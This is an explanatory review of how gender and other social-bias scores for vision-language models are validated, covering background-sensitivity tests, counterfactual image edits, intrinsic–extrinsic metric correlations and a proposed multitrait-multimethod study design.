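A gender-bias score should depend on how a model treats people of different genders, but men and women tend to appear in different surroundings in photographs, and a model may be reacting to those instead. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) altered the surroundings without changing the people, and found that two common scores often changed, in some cases by more than their original value. This is a problem for discriminant validity, although the largest percentage changes come from scores that started close to zero.

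### How surroundings can produce a gender gap

The gender of the person in an image can affect a model's output directly. It can also correlate with other features of the image, such as the objects in a room, that affect the output themselves. A benchmark that compares ordinary pictures of men and women measures both effects together.

Suppose we ask a model whether the person in a picture could be a cook. It answers "yes" for 60% of pictures taken in kitchens and 20% of other pictures, regardless of the person's gender. If half the women but a tenth of the men are pictured in kitchens, the model answers "yes" for 40% of the women and 24% of the men. The gap is 16 percentage points, even though the model treats men and women in the same setting identically.

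Blurring the background can change a gender-bias score only if surroundings differ by gender, and they do. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) showed that a classifier can guess gender better than chance from a list of the objects in a picture. Hirota and colleagues later repeated the test on four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. They balanced the numbers of men and women, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time, then reduced each picture to one feature and trained a classifier to guess the gender from it.

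| What the classifier received | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of detected objects | 76% | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Picture with the person blacked out | 61% | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| Colours only | 56% | 57% | 58% | 68% |
| Lighting only | 51% | 50% | 52% | 60% |

The blacked-out pictures still show most of the same objects, so the lower accuracy on them may only mean that a classifier learns more easily from a list of objects than from pixels. The lists may also include clothes such as ties and dresses, which are part of a person's appearance rather than the setting.

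### What happened to the scores

In the second step, the researchers altered one feature at a time, at three strengths. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred the background around the person, or shifted the colours or the brightness. Human raters who saw the most strongly altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

The bias score for six generative vision-language models was YGap. It uses 81 questions from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) about personality, skills and occupations, such as whether the person in the picture is selfish. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

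YGap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

For five CLIP-type models, the score was MaxSkew, the over-representation of one gender in search results, here the top 1,000. In both cases the researchers calculated the relative change:

Δ = 100 × |original score − score on the altered pictures| ÷ |original score|

Masking 10% of the objects changed the gender-bias score by about 20% on average for the generative model LLaVA-OneVision and by 16.6% for the CLIP model ViT-B/32. The weakest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166%. Among all the weakest alterations, the largest change was 175% for a generative model and 43% for a CLIP-type model. With stronger blur, these maximums rose to 203% and 51%.

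Changing the lighting altered the generative models' scores by less than 10%. It altered the CLIP-type models' scores by less than 3%, except on PHASE, where the change reached 13% for one model. PHASE is also the only one of the four collections in which lighting predicts gender clearly better than chance, which is consistent with scores changing more when the altered feature is correlated with gender.

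Lighting isn't a very strong control, though, because the largest change moved brightness by at most 30 steps on a scale of 255, which is much less noticeable than a black patch or a heavy blur. Part of the difference in results may come from how much each alteration disturbs the picture. Across all features and collections, the correlation between how well a feature predicted gender and Δ was only 0.31 for the generative models and 0.54 for the CLIP-type ones.

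### Large percentages from small gaps

The same absolute change produces a larger relative change when the original score is smaller. If a gap moves from 0.02 to 0.05, Δ is 150%, but if it moves by the same three percentage points from 0.20 to 0.23, Δ is only 15%.

LLaVA-OneVision's 166% is an example of this. The model said "yes" more often for women by 1.1 percentage points in the original pictures and 3.0 points in the blurred ones. No alteration in the study moved any model's YGap by more than about 2.1 points. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps that started below half a point, but a gap just above that limit can still produce a very large Δ.

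The gaps are small partly because YGap pools signed differences across questions. If a model answers "yes" ten points more often for men on "mechanic" and ten points more often for women on "nurse", the two differences cancel out, so a model with strong stereotypes can have a YGap near zero. The study that introduced the questions avoided this by testing each one separately, and found significant gender differences on more than 65% of the personality traits in every model.

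Models that avoid the questions also have small gaps. In a 2026 study of refusals, Hirota and colleagues found that three recent open models refused or answered "unsure" for between 71% and 90% of a sample from the same benchmark. A model that says "yes" at most 10% of the time can't have a gap of more than ten points, so Δ will tend to be unstable for newer models.

Changes in ranking also look larger than they are when models have similar gaps. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of five generative models to the second most biased when the researchers masked objects. But before masking, its gap was 0.65 points and the next two models had gaps of 0.68 and 0.72, so the three were practically tied.

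MaxSkew is better for comparing rankings because none of the original scores was close to zero. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published scores, between the five CLIP-type models' rankings before and after the weakest alterations.

| Collection | 10% of objects masked | Weak blur |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| FACET | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| MIAP | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PHASE | 0.9 | −0.3 |

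Masking mostly preserved the models' ranking. Blur preserved it on COCO-gender but not on PHASE, where the original scores were close together (0.18 to 0.21). With only five models, these correlations are very rough, but they suggest that the background affects how models compare on some datasets and not on others.

### Unusual pictures

Altering a picture can also skew a model's output by making the picture unusual. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photographs and found that an older type of image classifier began to label them as crossword puzzles and mazes, whichever parts were removed. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, were much less affected when the researchers dropped the patches from the input altogether. The CLIP-type models here are vision transformers, so the same method would be a cleaner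 way to remove objects.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that blurring the background also helped models recognise the main object, with LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy rising from 67.5% to 74.2%. Blurring may therefore increase the person's influence on a model's answer, which isn't the same as removing the influence of the surroundings.

The direction of the changes in MaxSkew fits this explanation. Each alteration gives 60 comparisons (five models, four collections and three strengths). Masking objects lowered the score in 59 comparisons, and blurring the background raised it in 59. If CLIP's apparent gender bias came mainly from backgrounds, blurring them should have lowered the score. The increase suggests that the models respond to the people themselves, and that sharp backgrounds may partly conceal this response.

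Hirota and colleagues argue mathematically that Δ should be small for any feature unrelated to gender. Their argument assumes that the alteration leaves the overall mix of that feature unchanged, as swapping backgrounds between pictures at random would. Blur and black patches don't meet this condition. If blurring halved a model's rate of "yes" answers for both men and women, the gender gap would also halve, giving a Δ of 50% even if their surroundings had been identical. A large Δ shows that the score is fragile, but not that the surroundings caused the original gap.

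An earlier study, *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023), gives clearer evidence of the problem without altering any pictures. It used a search system that compares only the words in captions, after replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones. The system has no information about gender, yet on a gender-balanced set of COCO pictures its MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for random results. Men and women appear in different scenes, so a search for a scene returns more of one gender. CLIP may still have a gender bias of its own, but this score can't distinguish CLIP from a system without one.

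### Whether gendered surroundings count as bias

A model that reacts to kitchens may harm women even if it ignores gender, because women's photographs would contain the same kitchens in real use as in the test. If an employer used the model in the earlier example to choose cooks from their photographs, it would favour women. If the model rejected people for management jobs because of the kitchens in their photographs, more women would lose out.

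*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. By that definition, the link between gender and a model's answers about cooks is spurious if only the kitchen in the picture affects those answers. A bias score meant to measure how a model reacts to gender should exclude this link, but one meant to measure how differently men and women fare in practice should include it, provided the test pictures resemble those the model is used on.

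This partly explains the design of the 2025 study. The original protocol for the questions removed pictures that showed a recognisable job and, in the collections with more background, cropped pictures to the person. Hirota and colleagues used full pictures because that is what models are usually given in practice. Their results therefore raise a fair concern about full pictures, but they overstate the problem for the original protocol, which had already removed some of the context. Cropped pictures can still show clothing, however. A model may attribute more skills to people in suits, and more of those people may be men.

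### Pairs that differ only in the person

A more direct test keeps the scene and changes the person. Smith and colleagues used an image editor to make a male and a female version of each of 3,973 COCO photographs. MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.23 on these edited images, compared with 0.26 on balanced ordinary photographs. If CLIP responded only to the surroundings, the two versions would rank side by side and MaxSkew would be close to zero.

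Smith and colleagues attribute much of the measured bias to surroundings because the range of scores across five models narrowed from 0.22–0.28 to 0.22–0.24. But the scores barely fell overall, which is evidence against that explanation. The editor also has biases. It might add pink clothes to make someone "more feminine" or a beard to make them "more masculine", and CLIP may be responding to those exaggerations. Hirota and colleagues avoided generated edits for this reason.

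Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in 48 photographs of people at work, producing 480 pictures that covered two genders and five racial groups. Models that had to choose between two versions of the same photograph favoured men when asked which showed the higher earner, and women when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. The scene can't explain either preference, because the two versions differed only in the face.

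The surroundings may still account for much of the gap on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on their edited pictures with those on the uncontrolled photographs from *VisBias*. They measured how far the answers for each gender differed from the answers overall. On the edited pictures, the difference was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men on a question about salary, and 79% and 88% smaller on one about education. The two sets also show different people and jobs, so the fixed scenes may not be the only cause. Face edits can also change a person's apparent age or expression, or leave a new face on a body that doesn't match it.

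### Reporting sensitivity next to the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of spurious features, since nobody can label and balance everything in a photograph. They propose that researchers report the average Δ with every bias score. In their example, a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%.

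The example shows why percentages are a poor way to report these changes. A 10% change in either direction puts the first model's score between 0.045 and 0.055, while a 50% change puts the second's between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model is less stable, but its highest bias score only equals the first model's lowest.

They also suggest a combined score, in which α sets how much stability matters:

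combined score = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

With Δ as a fraction, this equals the bias plus α times the absolute change, so a small original score no longer inflates the result. If α is 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045. The first gets the better (lower) score only if α is above 2, and the study doesn't recommend a value. Publishing the original and altered scores themselves would let readers decide how much weight to give the change and see whether an alteration raised or lowered the bias.

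A low Δ rules out only the influence of features that the researchers altered. Blurring the background leaves the person's clothes unchanged, so a model that favours people in suits could have a stable score that still measures its reaction to suits.

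## Why the measures agree in some cases and not in others

Association tests and search results agree closely in CLIP, but the other comparisons of bias scores found weaker, mixed or very limited agreement. The studies compared different things across different units of analysis, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | What it compared | Unit | Number | Result | What the two sides share |
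|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghate and colleagues | Association scores and search results | Pictures or texts within a group | About 1,000 per correlation for faces | Average correlation of 0.83 | The same cosines |
| *From Global to Local* | Bias in CLIP and in a model built on it | Models | 10 | 28 mostly weak correlations, the strongest 0.61 | The CLIP encoder and some of the pictures |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Share of women in training pictures and in generated ones | Occupations | More than 150 | More imbalance in the generated pictures for 56% | The prompts and the gender classifier |
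| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | One random seed and another | Scenes | About 600 | Correlation of 0.62 | Everything except the seed |
| Kazemi and colleagues, *Evaluating CLIP* | Inverted pictures and crime labels for real faces | Prompts | 1 | Both lean towards men (96% and about 63%) | Similar encoders |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Internal scores and forced guesses | Occupations | 15 | Opposite directions for several occupations | The model and the pictures |
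| Hirota and colleagues | MaxSkew before and after a small change to the surroundings | Models | 5 | Correlations from −0.3 to 1.0 | The models, the people and the formula |

The highest correlation these studies found between two different probes is between scores calculated from the same cosines. This is consistent with the idea that shared computation produces agreement, but the table can't prove it because the cases differ in almost every column. Studies of text-only models help more because some of them changed one of these factors and kept most of the others the same. In that literature, *intrinsic* measures score a model's internals and *extrinsic* measures score its results on a task.

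### Occupations or models

Whether two probes agree can depend on whether researchers compare occupations or models.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers, such as a physician and a secretary. They scored each occupation by how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. They calculated the scores once from next-word predictions and again from answers to multiple-choice prompts. Within each model, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more across 40 occupations.

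The order of the models was much less stable than the order of the occupations. Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias of the four models before prompting (36.9%), but the second lowest when the prompt included worked examples (25.7%). The rank correlation across the four models, calculated from the published averages, is only 0.4. Four models are far too few to estimate the correlation well, but these results show that measures can agree almost perfectly about occupations and still rank models differently.

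If two studies disagree because they used different units, the same scores should give a high correlation over one unit and a low correlation over the other. Only two rows of the table above compare models, one covering ten models and the other five, so developers can't use most of the evidence on multimodal models to decide which model to choose.

### Five meanings of "bias"

The studies also use the word "bias" for at least five constructs.

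| Construct | Example | Probes that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | "Engineer" lies closer to men than "nurse" does | Association tests, and differences between prompts in generation audits |
| Default | The model draws a man when the prompt says only "a person" | Generation audits and inversion probes |
| Unequal task performance | The model finds the right caption more often for pictures of men | Gaps in recall or accuracy |
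| Amplification of the training data | Men are 82% of the mechanics in the training pictures and 94% in the generated ones | Generation audits compared with the training data |
| Unexpressed stereotype knowledge | A florist's picture lies near female words, but the model guesses "male" | Internal scores compared with outputs |

One probe can respond to more than one kind of bias. If a search for "a smart person" returns mostly men, which raises MaxSkew, the cause may be an association between men and intelligence or a male default that affects every query. An association test would detect only the association.

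### Association without unequal performance, and the reverse

Association and unequal performance can each occur without the other. In this invented example, two encoders process pictures of men and women, and all pictures within a group have the same cosines.

| Cosine of the picture with | Encoder A, men | Encoder A, women | Encoder B, men | Encoder B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career words | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
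| Family words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Its own caption | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The closest wrong caption | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In encoder A, career and family words are equally close to men and women, so the association score is zero. But the encoder picks the right caption for every man and for no woman. Encoder B picks the right caption for everyone, yet career words are 0.04 closer to men and family words are 0.04 closer to women, so its association score is 0.08 before dividing by the standard deviation.

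In real models, associating work with men could still be correlated with captioning pictures of working women badly. Training data with few pictures of women at work might cause both. But a low correlation wouldn't show that either measure is faulty.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, make a related argument about the people who use a model. They imagine four groups, from the north, east, west and south, and a classifier that labels texts as positive, negative or neutral. The vocabulary has seven words: the four group names, a positive word, a negative word and a neutral word. Each group uses only one of these names, always another group's and always in a negative sense. Only southerners write "northern".

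The classifier learns that all four names are negative, which is an association bias against every group. Suppose a developer removes the bias against northerners by making "northern" equally likely in positive, negative and neutral texts. This doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, and it may give southerners worse results because the classifier can no longer use the word to judge the sentiment of their texts.

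The harm to southerners isn't certain. Half of all uses of the word in the example are negative, so a classifier that receives only "northern" and defaults to the most common label would still be right. But the argument doesn't depend on that harm. Removing an association with a group's name helps that group as users only if its members use the name more often than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it, such as the finding that Democrats on Twitter mention the Republican party more than Republicans do. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the group use them differently.

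This argument applies only partly to images. In most image studies, the groups are the people in the pictures, not the users, so how an encoder represents women can directly affect its performance on pictures of women. However, a zero association score doesn't guarantee equal performance, as encoder A shows.

Cabello and colleagues also compared three association measures with two performance gaps, which are differences in how well a model predicts the words that men and women would choose to fill a blank. They conclude from 13 language models that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but give only the sign of each correlation. Rank correlations between the sizes of the scores and the gaps, calculated from the published figures, range from −0.25 to 0.71. One version of WEAT has a correlation of 0.71 with one of the gaps, which would be significant if it were the only one tested (p is about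 0.006). Another version has a correlation of −0.25 with the same gap. The logical argument for independence is sound, but these 13 models are poor evidence that bias and fairness are unrelated in practice.

### Matching what the two scores measure

The text-only debate began with *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, in which Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word vectors, deliberately strengthened or weakened their biases, and used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no relationship between the vectors' WEAT scores and the systems' bias that held for all tasks and languages. The pronoun task did show a moderate positive correlation for word2vec vectors, but not for fastText vectors.

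WEAT and the pronoun task may have measured different stereotypes. Two of the three WEAT word lists for gender compare mathematics or science with the arts, whereas the pronoun task is about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the words for WEAT from the pronoun task. Across 45 sets of word vectors, the correlation between the two measures was then 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard WEAT lists.

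This is good evidence that a mismatch can hide a relationship, but it makes the benefit of using the right words in WEAT look larger than it is. Katô and Miyao also changed which biases they strengthened or weakened. In the matched experiment, they pushed the vectors for occupations towards or away from a gender, which affects both scores directly. In the other experiment, they altered words related to the WEAT lists, so there may have been less bias about occupations for the pronoun task to detect.

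Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, found few significant positive correlations between the two kinds of metric across 19 ready-made language models. They compared an association test that used pleasant and unpleasant words with the toxicity of generated text. When they replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation for gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. This comparison covers only 12 of the 19 models, because the others weren't suited to generating text. For two systems that detect toxic comments, the correlations for gender were still only 0.04 and 0.17 with the new words.

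If two probes disagree because they measure different constructs, each should agree with other probes of its own construct, and matching the stereotype and the groups should bring the two probes closer. Hate speech detection in Katô and Miyao's study didn't fit this pattern, because its correlations with WEAT stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so perhaps no word list captures what the detector responds to.

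Matching can also create agreement that has little to do with the construct. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic score that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic scores when both used the same dataset. When the intrinsic score was calculated on a different dataset, r² was only 0.025 (a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative). The high correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues found may also be largely due to overlap, since both scores came from the same sentences, formula and model weights. Using a single formula made the scores comparable, as intended, but it also made the comparison more like a test of reliability.

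### Noise and a narrow range of models

Scores from single seeds in *IMPLICIT-Bench* correlated with each other at only 0.62, so we'd expect even a perfectly reliable measure of the same construct to correlate with a single-seed score at no more than √0.62, or about 0.79. When noise is the problem, repeats of one probe also disagree with each other, and averaging more repeats of each probe raises the correlation between the two probes. Sivakumar and colleagues describe earlier work on text models that found no significant correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and suggested that the choice of sentence templates and test words affects the result. A probe whose score depends on such choices is unreliable in the same sense.

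The correlation can also be low because the models tested have similar levels of bias. Even if repeated runs agree to within a percentage point, the order of the models is mostly chance when their scores all lie within a point of each other. Adding models with more varied bias should then raise the correlation without making the line fitted to the two sets of scores much steeper. If the scores have nothing in common, the line stays flat however varied the models are.

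The ten CLIP models in *From Global to Local* had similar accuracy, which may have narrowed their range of bias. Katô and Miyao artificially widened the range of bias in their word vectors, so their correlations of around 0.9 may be higher than a developer would find among unaltered ones.

### Bias that changes during further training

Two reliable probes of the same construct can disagree if one measures a model before further training and the other afterwards. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model they trained further to identify people's occupations from online biographies.

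One study measured how strongly a model linked each occupation with "she" or "he" before further training, and how often it classified the biographies of women and men correctly afterwards. The two scores correlated at 0.43 across 28 occupations. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation was 0.59 across 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay". In a regression, most of the relationship was explained by the data used for the further training, such as the share of women among the biographies for each occupation. Similar stereotypes exist in both sets of training data, so the two scores can agree even if little bias carries over from the first training to the second.

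Changing the starting model gave more direct evidence. When researchers replaced RoBERTa's original weights with random ones, the gaps after training on biographies still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. Reducing the original bias also had little effect, and the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. The original model mattered more for toxic comments, where the correlation was 0.64 and starting from random weights somewhat reduced the typical bias.

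The final gaps follow the new data and hardly change with the starting model, as we'd expect if further training replaces the earlier bias. But the new data's influence isn't easy to control. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation, the gaps barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals). The wording of the biographies presumably still differed by gender.

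The same explanation could apply to *From Global to Local*, although its CLIP encoders stayed frozen, whereas Steed and colleagues continued to train RoBERTa itself.

### Internal scores as early warnings

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers not to use WEAT to measure bias in models, although they still consider it useful for describing bias in human texts. Their advice is reasonable for a developer who can test the finished system, but less helpful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't test every product that other companies will build on it.

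For that developer, an easy-to-compute internal score could serve as an early warning. Sivakumar and colleagues' results support this use for models adapted only by prompting. Age biases also persisted strongly in question answering (correlations of at least 0.98), though nationality biases persisted less reliably (at least 0.42). *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) adds that reducing bias in an earlier round of training can also reduce it in later tasks, which suggests that a model's starting point can matter.

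A good early warning should miss few harmful models, but a correlation doesn't measure how many it misses. In Katô and Miyao's results, word vectors with a WEAT score of zero still led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. So although a high score is a good reason to investigate, a score of zero doesn't justify skipping the test of the finished system.

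The case for internal scores is strongest when a company uses the embeddings directly, as in image search with CLIP. Ghate and colleagues point out that most of the discouraging studies trained their models further, which can introduce new associations. Without that step, both scores depend on the same cosines. This overlap makes the correlation of 0.83 weak evidence of validity, but it is also why one score can predict the other.

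## Designing a study that tests agreement across all four probes

To test whether the four probes agree, researchers could measure several constructs with each probe and put the correlations between the measurements in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske explained how to interpret this kind of matrix in 1959, but no published study seems to have made one for bias in image-and-text models.

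### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every score as a combination of a trait (here a construct, such as gender-career association) and a method (here a probe). The meaning of a correlation in the matrix depends on whether the two scores share a trait, a method, both or neither.

| Construct | Probe | What the correlation reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, repeated | Reliability |
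| Same | Different | Convergent validity |
| Different | Same | Shared method variance and any real link between the constructs |
| Different | Different | Any real link between the constructs and any overlap between the probes |

They propose four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Different measures of the same construct should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
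2. These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither construct nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more with another method's measure of the same construct than with its own method's measures of other constructs.
4. The constructs should show the same pattern of relationships within and across methods.

The last three criteria test discriminant validity, but they mean little if the first one fails. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared psychological profiles that two text-analysis tools had produced. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and scores for different traits correlated just as weakly. Two sets of random numbers would give the same result, so the weak correlation between different traits is not good evidence for the paper's interpretation that neither tool confuses distinct constructs.

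### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, researchers measure three constructs in three ways across 100 independent systems. Each system consists of an encoder with an image generator and a captioning model built on it.

| Construct | Embeddings (E) | Generated images (I) | Captions (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-career association (G) | How much closer career words lie to men than family words do | Share of men in pictures for career prompts, minus their share for family prompts | How much more often captions mention work for men than for women in the same scene |
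| Race-valence association (R) | How much closer pleasant words lie to White than to Black faces, compared with unpleasant words | Share of White people in pictures of "a kind person", minus their share for "a cruel person" | How much more pleasant captions are for White than for Black people in the same scene |
| General accuracy (A) | Share of pictures matched with the right caption | Share of pictures that show what the prompt asks for | Share of captions that are correct |

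The following correlations are invented. E-G is the gender-career score from embeddings, and the other labels work the same way. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between different measures of the same construct are in bold.

| | E-G | E-R | E-A | I-G | I-R | I-A | C-G | C-R | C-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-G | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| E-R | 0.47 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
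| E-A | 0.34 | 0.33 | (0.95) | | | | | | |
| I-G | **0.42** | 0.06 | 0.11 | (0.75) | | | | | |
| I-R | 0.05 | **0.08** | 0.05 | 0.30 | (0.70) | | | | |
| I-A | 0.08 | 0.04 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.22 | (0.90) | | | |
| C-G | **0.36** | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.42** | 0.05 | 0.08 | (0.60) | | |
| C-R | 0.05 | **0.03** | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.10** | 0.04 | 0.20 | (0.55) | |
| C-A | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.64** | 0.11 | 0.05 | **0.56** | 0.16 | 0.15 | (0.90) |

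Accuracy meets the first three criteria easily. Its three measures correlate with each other at 0.56 to 0.64, and none of them correlates above 0.34 with anything else, so they seem to measure one property.

The gender-career scores correlate at 0.36 to 0.42, well above their correlations with other constructs in other probes (0.05 to 0.11), which supports a shared construct. But E-G correlates slightly more with the race score from the same embeddings (0.47) than with the other gender scores, so it fails the third criterion. The failure is marginal, since with 100 models a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.57. Campbell and Fiske thought most measures of individual differences would fail this criterion. E-G probably measures gender-career association along with something that affects every score from embeddings, such as how cleanly the encoder separates any two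 sets of words.

The race-valence scores correlate at only 0.03 to 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with 100 models. Their reliabilities are 0.55 to 0.80, so noise alone can't explain the low correlations, and the scores apparently measure different things.

The clearest sign of shared method variance is the correlation between gender and racial bias, which is 0.47 within embeddings but only 0.05 or 0.06 across probes. Someone who used association tests alone would conclude that models with more gender bias also have more racial bias. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case in a study of attitudes towards authority. People's attitudes towards their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which alone would suggest a general attitude towards authority. But interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10.

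The fourth criterion is not met either. Within each probe, gender and race are the most strongly linked pair of constructs, but across probes gender is more closely related to accuracy than to race. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for this criterion that correlates the pattern within one method with the pattern within another. The index would be high for embeddings and captions, at about 0.99, but it compares only three pairs of numbers and ignores the different pattern across probes.

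### One family of encoders

CLIP can't generate pictures, so researchers can't run all four probes on it directly. They can get around this by starting with many encoders and building the other models on top of them:

1. Run association tests and inversion on each encoder.
2. Train an image generator on each text encoder, with the same pictures, architecture and settings every time, and audit its output.
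3. Connect each image encoder to the same language model, as *From Global to Local* did with ten CLIP models, and measure gaps between groups in the captions.
4. Repeat every measurement with new seeds, prompts and pictures to estimate its reliability.

The generator and the captioning model use different halves of CLIP, so an association test that compares words with words may better predict the generated pictures, and one that compares pictures with pictures may better predict the captions. Researchers should run both versions and a third that mixes words and pictures. They also need a graded score for inversion, because the percentage of men or women is often close to 0 or 100%.

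A study with 85 encoders could detect a correlation of 0.3, but it would need a lot of compute. The inversion protocol of Kazemi and colleagues would require 85,000 runs of 3,400 steps for just ten prompts. If a small generator takes 500 GPU-hours to train and a captioning model takes 100, training one of each for every encoder would take 51,000 GPU-hours, not counting the encoders themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,050 GPU-hours to test 53 existing language models on 56 benchmarks.

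A low correlation in this study could still mean either that the probes measure different things or that the generator's own training pictures have overwritten the encoder's bias. To find out which, researchers could deliberately train some encoders on captions that exaggerate a stereotype and some generators on skewed pictures. If the audit detects bias from the skewed pictures but not from the altered encoders, it works and the encoder's bias hasn't reached the output.

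A high correlation wouldn't prove that the probes measure the same thing. All the scores depend on the same encoder, so its general quality could raise or lower them together, which is why the matrix includes accuracy. Fixing the generator's training data also removes a major difference between commercial generators, so the probes might agree much less across those. Small generators trained for a study may also behave differently from large ones.

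### Correcting for unreliable scores

*Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation* gives the formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 for removing the effect of noise from a correlation. In terms of reliability, it is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

For example, a generation audit might have a reliability of 0.62, as single seeds did in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, and an association test might have a reliability of 0.50. If their scores correlate at 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.50), or about 0.54. This estimates how strongly the two probes would correlate if both were perfectly reliable, but it doesn't remove the noise from their actual scores.

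The correction also makes comparisons within a matrix fairer. In the worked example, caption scores are less reliable than embedding scores, which lowers their correlations more. Gender and race scores correlate at 0.47 in embeddings and 0.20 in captions before correction, and at 0.57 and 0.35 after it. Correction therefore reduces the difference from 0.27 to 0.22, which still suggests more shared method variance in embeddings, but less than the uncorrected scores did.

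It's easy to correct too much. If the reliabilities in the first example were 0.30 and 0.25, the corrected correlation would be 1.10, which is impossible. Correction also increases the uncertainty. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.60. Dividing both ends by the same factor as before gives −0.12 to 1.07, so the corrected value of 0.54 is too uncertain to be of much use.

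The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks point out in *Correction for Attenuation of the Multiple Correlation Coefficient Given Non-Independent Error Scores* that standard corrections ignore correlated errors. An AI judge that often mislabels women as men can push both scores in the same direction if it labels both the generated pictures and the captions. The observed correlation is then already too high, and the correction raises it further.

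Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation next to the corrected one. They should also estimate reliability by varying everything they want the result to generalise over, including both prompts and seeds.

### How many models the study needs

The usual approximation for the number of models, with a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation r, is:

number of models ≈ 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

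The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the study needs about 29 independent models. For a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85. Spearman correlations require slightly more models.

These figures are for the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the probes have reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.50, the expected observed correlation is 0.28, and the study needs about 99 models instead of 29. Making the probes more reliable may be much cheaper than training another 70 encoders.

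Comparing two correlations, as the third criterion requires, is even harder. Researchers would need about 276 models in each of two separate sets to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3. The number differs when both correlations come from the same models, but a few dozen would rarely be enough.

Models that share training data or architecture also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose 85 encoders come from 17 datasets, five from each, and encoders from the same dataset correlate at 0.7 on both bias scores. If the two scores are otherwise unrelated, the 85 encoders provide about as much information as 85 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 29, independent ones. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belong to 31 families, allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals.

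### Separating constructs, probes and noise

Reading a matrix by eye gives a rough idea of how much each score depends on the construct and the probe. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates this with an equation for each score:

score = a × construct + b × probe + remainder

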